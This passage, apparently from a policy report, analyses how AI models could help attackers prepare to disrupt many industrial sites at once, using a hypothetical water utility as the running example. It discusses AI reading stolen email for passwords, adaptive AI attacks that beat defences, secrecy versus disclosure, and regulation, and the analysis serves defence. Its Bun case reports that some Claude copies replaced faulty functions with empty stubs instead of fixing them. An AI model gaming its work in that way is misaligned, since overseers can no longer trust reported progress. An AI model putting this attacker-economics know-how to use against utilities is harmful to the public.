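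They also tested what it costs to have models read stolen documents, using half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Inexpensive models read the whole collection for $60 to $100 and found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as an ordinary search tool, with fewer false alarms. Reading that much email from each of 1,000 sites would cost $60,000 to $100,000 at 2025 prices.

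A model could probably find, for about the same price, the email in which Alder Valley's contractor sent the address list. It would need more than a search to work out what the list means and whether the crew has changed anything since. The Enron test covered passwords, card numbers and personal secrets, which are easier to recognise than an out-of-date drawing.

Running more copies of an AI attacker doesn't shorten every task. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that an attacker who sends a deceptive email has to wait for a person to open it, and that intruders often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Some knowledge of a process also takes time to gather. Without the historian's records, even a thousand copies would have to wait for a hot August day to see how fast the hill tank empties.

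### Working without a test system

The best-documented example of parallel AI labour is a software project with an unusually good way to check the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

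The copies shared written guides on how to translate common patterns, and Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. But about two minutes into the full run, the copies began undoing one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. Later, some copies replaced faulty functions with empty ones instead of fixing them. Sumner was watching and could stop the work at any time, and none of these mistakes reached a user.

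Two more copies reviewed every line as the code was written. None of the completed first draft worked. After Sumner reorganised it, the compiler, which checks code before it can run, reported about 16,000 errors.

The copies then worked through those errors and a suite of tests that made more than a million checks. The tests were in a third language, so they applied equally to the old program and the new one. The programmer Simon Willison called this "a crucial enabling factor" on the day Sumner published his account (Willison, 2026). In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. After every test passed, the new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, most of them in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

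An attacker preparing to disrupt 1,000 plants has nothing like Bun's test suite for the site-specific work. They could have a model build a simulation from stolen files, but the simulation would repeat any mistakes in those files. If Alder Valley's drawings show the wrong make for Pump 3, the simulation would too. Other copies of the model could review the plan, as they did with Bun, but after review alone, Bun's draft still didn't run.

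The comparison exaggerates the attacker's difficulty in one respect. Bun had to do thousands of things correctly, whereas an attacker who wants an outage may need only one change to work. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* examines an attacker who has no simulator and gets only one try, because operators who notice a problem will investigate and remove the intruder. The researchers used only an abstract diagram of how sensors, controls and equipment affect one another to look for the sensors whose false readings would shut a plant down fastest.

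They tested their choices in 748 simulations of a chemical plant and got results comparable to earlier work that had relied on detailed knowledge. So a simple shutdown may take less site-specific work than most researchers have assumed. The attacker would still need a diagram of each plant, a way in, and a way to falsify the right reading.

### How mistakes add up

Small risks add up when one mistake can reveal a whole campaign. An attacker secretly preparing 100 sites, with an independent 2% chance of such a mistake at each, has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of making none. To have an even chance of preparing 1,000 sites unnoticed, the attacker would have to reduce the risk at each site to about one in 1,400.

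Carlini and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to attackers. They write that if a model's errors make 10% of attempts fail, a criminal loses only 10% of the value. That is reasonable for extortion, where failing against one victim doesn't ruin the attacks on others, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who must stay undetected at every site until attacking them all on the same day.

The 13% figure also assumes that mistakes at different sites are unrelated. The same mistake can occur at several sites with the same equipment, because a bug in the attacker's code for a PLC will probably appear wherever that PLC is used. In each row of the table below, every site has a 2% chance of a revealing mistake, so the average number of affected sites is always two.

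| Cause of the mistakes in 100 sites | Chance that nothing goes wrong | Sites affected if something does |
|---|---|---|
| Something different at each site | 13% | Usually one to four |
| A bug for each of four products, with 25 sites per product | 92% | At least 25 |
| A single bug for one product used everywhere | 98% | All 100 |

Shared equipment therefore gives the attacker a much better chance of staying hidden and a small chance of losing everything at once. Faulty code like Triton's, loaded into the same safety system at a hundred plants, might have shut down many of them on the same day. But an attacker can often find this kind of bug by first testing on a single PLC. The mistakes that remain are mostly about individual sites, and those add up as in the first row.

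An unexpected setting on one device can also protect others from an automated attack. CERT Polska found that when the attack on a wind or solar farm failed at one device, it didn't continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. A more capable AI agent would presumably have tried the next device.

Lohn examines what happens when attackers can adapt like this. Today's self-spreading malware repeats one method, so against a given target its attempts usually all succeed or all fail. If an AI makes each attempt different, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of defences it must pass. If it also learns from its failures, and a defence stays broken once beaten, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of defences. In that case, the defenders' best hope is to notice one of the attempts.

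In Lohn's example, a target has 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through unnoticed is below 5%. With only two such defences, the same formula gives a single attacker about a 14% chance of getting through unnoticed. An attacker who tried 1,000 utilities with two such defences each could expect to get into about 140 of them.

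These results depend on defenders repairing everything the intruder broke, and they cover one target at a time. If 1,000 utilities bought the same defences, an attacker who had learned to get past them at the first utility would need far fewer attempts at the others, so defenders would have far fewer chances to notice.

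## Whether keeping documentation secret protects these systems

An attacker who has to learn about each site separately will usually want its documents, so the site's owner could try to guard them more closely. Security experts have long distrusted this kind of protection, which they call security through obscurity.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The distrust of secrecy goes back to the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it, is that the system should not "demand secrecy" and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

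Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He wanted the part that has to stay secret to be small and easy to replace. He didn't claim that armies should publish their ciphers or that secrecy is never useful.

By that standard, Alder Valley Water's password is a good secret because the utility can change it in minutes if it is stolen. Its address list is a bad one because moving the tank level from memory address 112 would require engineers to alter the PLC's program, the operators' screens and the historian together, and a mistake could make the tank overflow. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) published with CISA and other partners in 2024, warns that such details are unlikely to change within five years and may last for 20 or more.

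However, Kerckhoffs's principle is advice for designers. It doesn't address whether the owner of an old PLC that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it should publish the manual.

### Anderson's argument

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* explains the result with a model of software testing. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that another hour reveals a security bug is about *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

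Suppose that hiding the source code makes bugs five times harder to find. The attacker's chance of success per hour is still *K/t*, because the vendor's testers had the same handicap. They did only a fifth as much effective testing, which left the program five times less reliable and offset the attacker's extra difficulty in finding bugs.

The proof assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. The last assumption is clearly false for industrial and legacy systems. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and he notes that customers may have good reason to delay an update that could stop a critical system.

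If Alder Valley never updates its PLC, the bugs that friendly researchers find will stay in it. The effects then no longer cancel, and secrecy slows attackers by the full factor of five. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for equipment that nobody can fix.

Fast AI analysis weakens the case for secrecy, because a job that takes five times as long without documentation can still be short. Suppose an analyst needs 30 days to find a way into a controller with the manufacturer's internal documents and 150 days without them. Secrecy gives the owner an extra 120 days, perhaps enough to reach the next planned outage. If AI made both jobs a hundred times faster, the extra time would shrink to about 29 hours.

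Defenders can use the same AI, but they have to find far more bugs. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000, so the chance of having found the attacker's bug first is only 0.1%. If AI gave both sides a hundred times as many hours for their money, the defender's chance would rise to about 10%, but the attacker could find a bug for what ten hours of work used to cost. Real bugs aren't equally hard to find, so defenders would probably do better than this if owners install the fixes.

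Anderson's example of bank equipment suggests that obscure systems are often safe because of a lack of interest rather than a lack of documents. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry took any interest. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. AI greatly reduces the effort needed to examine obscure systems in this way.

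### Swire's account

Whether to disclose something also depends on who could use it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, law professor Swire (2004) sorts information by how much disclosing it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. This table uses Swire's category names and adds industrial examples.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
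| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the town Alder Valley serves | Open source: the design of a well-tested encryption method |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: Alder Valley's address list | Information sharing: a flaw in a widely used PLC |

Publishing the address list would help an attacker, and no outsider could use it to improve Alder Valley's defences. A flaw in a common PLC is different because thousands of owners need to know about it. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them and nobody can reach them privately or order them to act. American water utilities fit that description fairly well.

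Swire (2001) also argues, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, that secrecy works best against a first attempt. He compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but afterwards he and his friends will walk around it. Attackers can probe most software repeatedly, so they eventually learn its secrets.

Dave Aitel (2004), a security specialist, objected on a mailing list that an attacker can run his own copy of any program as often as he likes. Swire replied that attackers don't always have continuous access, for example when the program runs on somebody else's system. Both are right about industrial equipment, because an attacker can test a spare PLC as often as he likes but doesn't have continuous access to Alder Valley's pumps and pipes.

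Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass repeatedly without learning where it is. This suggests that utilities should be especially careful with documents that describe their alarms and monitoring.

### American rules

The US energy regulator, FERC, restricts access to what it calls critical energy/electric infrastructure information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *18 CFR § 388.113* (2020) includes in this category "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" that could help someone plan an attack. Such information is exempt from freedom of information requests, although FERC can release it to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

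The rule covers information that FERC produces or that others submit to it. It can keep a substation's design out of a public archive, and so out of most training data, but it doesn't protect the utility's own copy.

CIP-011, a standard from the grid reliability organisation NERC, applies to utilities' own files. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2023) describes the protected material as information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to important grid computers or threaten their security. Utilities must have methods for identifying this information and handling it securely. Mejia (2026) writes in *CIP-011-3 R1* that the standard is one of the areas compliance monitors are focusing on this year.

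CIP-011 covers the electricity grid, so Alder Valley Water could email its address list to every contractor in the state without breaking it.

### The complete record

The 2024 guidance from Australia and its partners tells owners to find out who has copies of their engineering data. Vendors and consultants may have copies, and others may remain on old laptops or in email accounts. Antivirus software may also send files outside the organisation unnoticed. ASD's ACSC compares an adversary's detailed knowledge of a plant to a foothold in an office network, which implies that a utility should respond to stolen drawings as urgently as to an intruder.

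In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and others asked owners to put more of this information in writing. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* recommends a continually updated "definitive record" of each system, including its equipment, its connections and the consequences of failure. It advises owners to compile the record from drawings, configuration files, network monitoring and what staff can tell them.

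The NCSC acknowledges that the result is "a high-value target". It also warns that documents can be more dangerous together than separately. Alder Valley's address list shows which number controls a pump, and a safety study might show what happens when that pump stops suddenly. A thief with both would know what to change and why. The NCSC adds that deep knowledge lets attackers choose equipment that is hard to replace, which would prolong an outage.

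A complete record would also make it possible to steal information that nobody can steal today. If the two senior operators wrote down that the Mill Street main is weak, a thief could read it, but if they retired without recording it, the next crew might crack the main by accident.

The record is still worth keeping, because a utility can't disconnect equipment it doesn't know about. Some of the attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 got in through modems that nobody had recorded. Many organisations seem to lack even a basic inventory. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a survey in which 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an inventory programme, though the survey wasn't specifically about industrial equipment. Riotta's *OT operators urged to map networks or risk major blind spots* reports that analysts doubt owners can fully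 map decades-old networks.

The agencies disagree somewhat about where to keep the record. ASD's ACSC prefers a protected store separate from both the office network and the internet. The NCSC accepts that an office system may be safer if the industrial network is too old for modern access controls. Crews must be able to reach the record during an attack, when the office network may be down. Alder Valley could keep a printed copy, which no remote intruder could read, in a locked cabinet and store the safety study apart from the address list.

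ASD's ACSC also suggests planting files that raise an alarm when somebody opens them. An AI that reads every file it finds might be more likely to set off the alarm than a person who opens only a few promising documents, unless the attacker copies the files and reads them on a disconnected computer.

### What secrecy costs defenders

Rules about sensitive information have kept some utilities from using helpful software. Energy Central's *NERC CIP in the cloud* explains that until January 2024, many electric utilities effectively couldn't use online services that needed protected information about grid computers. The obstacle was mainly the phrase "storage locations" in an older standard, not an explicit ban. The revised standards allow such services (Tom Alrich, 2025, *Upcoming NERC webinar on BCSI*), but according to Energy Central, many utilities seem not to have realised this when the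 change took effect.

Worries about confidentiality could also keep a utility from giving its drawings to a hosted AI model that looks for weaknesses, while a thief with those drawings can use any model. The utility has a legitimate reason to hesitate apart from confidentiality. ASD's ACSC (2026) advises owners to consider whether a new connection would make the plant depend on outside services and therefore harder to isolate in an emergency. A model running on the utility's own computers would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable.

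By keeping their COBOL private, banks also make AI models less useful for modernising old bank software, because the models were trained on very little of that code. A bank can give a model its own code, but the model will still have little information about how other banks solved the same problems.

Secrecy also keeps out researchers who would report what they found. It helped hide the weakness in one of TETRA's encryption algorithms for decades. *Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003) describes an older example, a weakness in master-key locks that locksmiths and criminals had known about for more than a century. Nobody discussed it in public, so building owners had little chance of learning about it.

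Attempts to silence researchers can draw attention to their findings. In 2003, Citibank sought an order to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash-machine systems that they had described in court. The researchers published a report just before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

The NCSC wants manufacturers to give owners comprehensive documentation freely. Manufacturers could do that without publishing every internal design document online. However, a manual that goes to ten thousand customers won't stay secret for long, so guarding it achieves less than guarding a single site's files.

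### Protection that survives a theft

Kerckhoffs's principle can also serve as a test for a plant: assume the attacker has every document, and ask what still stops him.

| Measure | What it can do after a complete theft of documents | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Reject commands from anyone without a current password or key | Stolen credentials, or devices too old to check them |
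| Network separation | Stop an intruder in the office from reaching the PLCs | A forgotten modem or a contractor's connection |
| One-way link | Let readings out while blocking commands from outside | An intruder who enters by another route |
| Manual operation | Keep the service running with the computers off | An outage longer than the staff can manage |
| Physical safety device | Limit damage whatever the PLC does | Neglect, or a kind of damage it wasn't built for |

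Alder Valley could fit a surge tank, a vessel that absorbs sudden changes in pressure, to protect the Mill Street main. An attacker who had read everything about the tank still couldn't switch it off over the network. At Natanz, by contrast, a computer controlled the system that released excess gas, so the attackers could stop it from responding. A surge tank wouldn't keep the pumps running, though, so the town could still lose its water.

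Owners can't easily add authentication to an old PLC. If they can't replace an insecure protocol, the NCSC recommends wrapping its traffic in a protected connection. Where even a slight delay would be dangerous, as in some safety systems, it recommends relying on separation and monitoring instead. Since the Triton attack, agencies have also advised owners to separate safety networks from ordinary controls.

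For long outages, manual operation and spare equipment matter most. ASD's ACSC tells owners to work out the smallest set of equipment that can provide the essential service. For some generators, that may be just the generator, a controller and fuel. A utility that has practised running on that minimum is less exposed to an attacker who understands its other equipment.

Regulators have begun to apply such measures to sites that seem too small to matter individually. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a standard that requires low-impact grid sites to authenticate remote users, because an attacker could target many of them in a coordinated attack. Unlike secrecy, authentication protects a site even when an attacker has already learned all about the same equipment at another site.

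### Leaving manuals out of training data

AI developers could remove sensitive industrial documents from their models' training data. This would make it harder for a model to recall how an obscure product works, but an attacker could put the manual in the prompt. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, putting filtered information in the prompt was enough to restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering would therefore have the most effect on attackers who don't know what to look for. In Monterrey, Claude noticed the industrial gateway although the attacker hadn't asked about one. A model with less training on industrial systems might have missed it, unless text on the server made its purpose obvious. But a filtered model might also miss an exposed gateway when a defender is using it, and a small utility without specialists may rely on a general-purpose model to find one. Every developer of a capable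 model would also have to filter, including those who release open-weight models.

The case for removing material from training data is stronger for leaked site documents, such as the project files and drawings that ransomware groups publish. Other utilities have little legitimate use for Alder Valley's address list, so removing it would hardly hurt defenders. Developers could also exclude plant documents that customers upload. An attacker could still download and search a leak, but would have to find it first.
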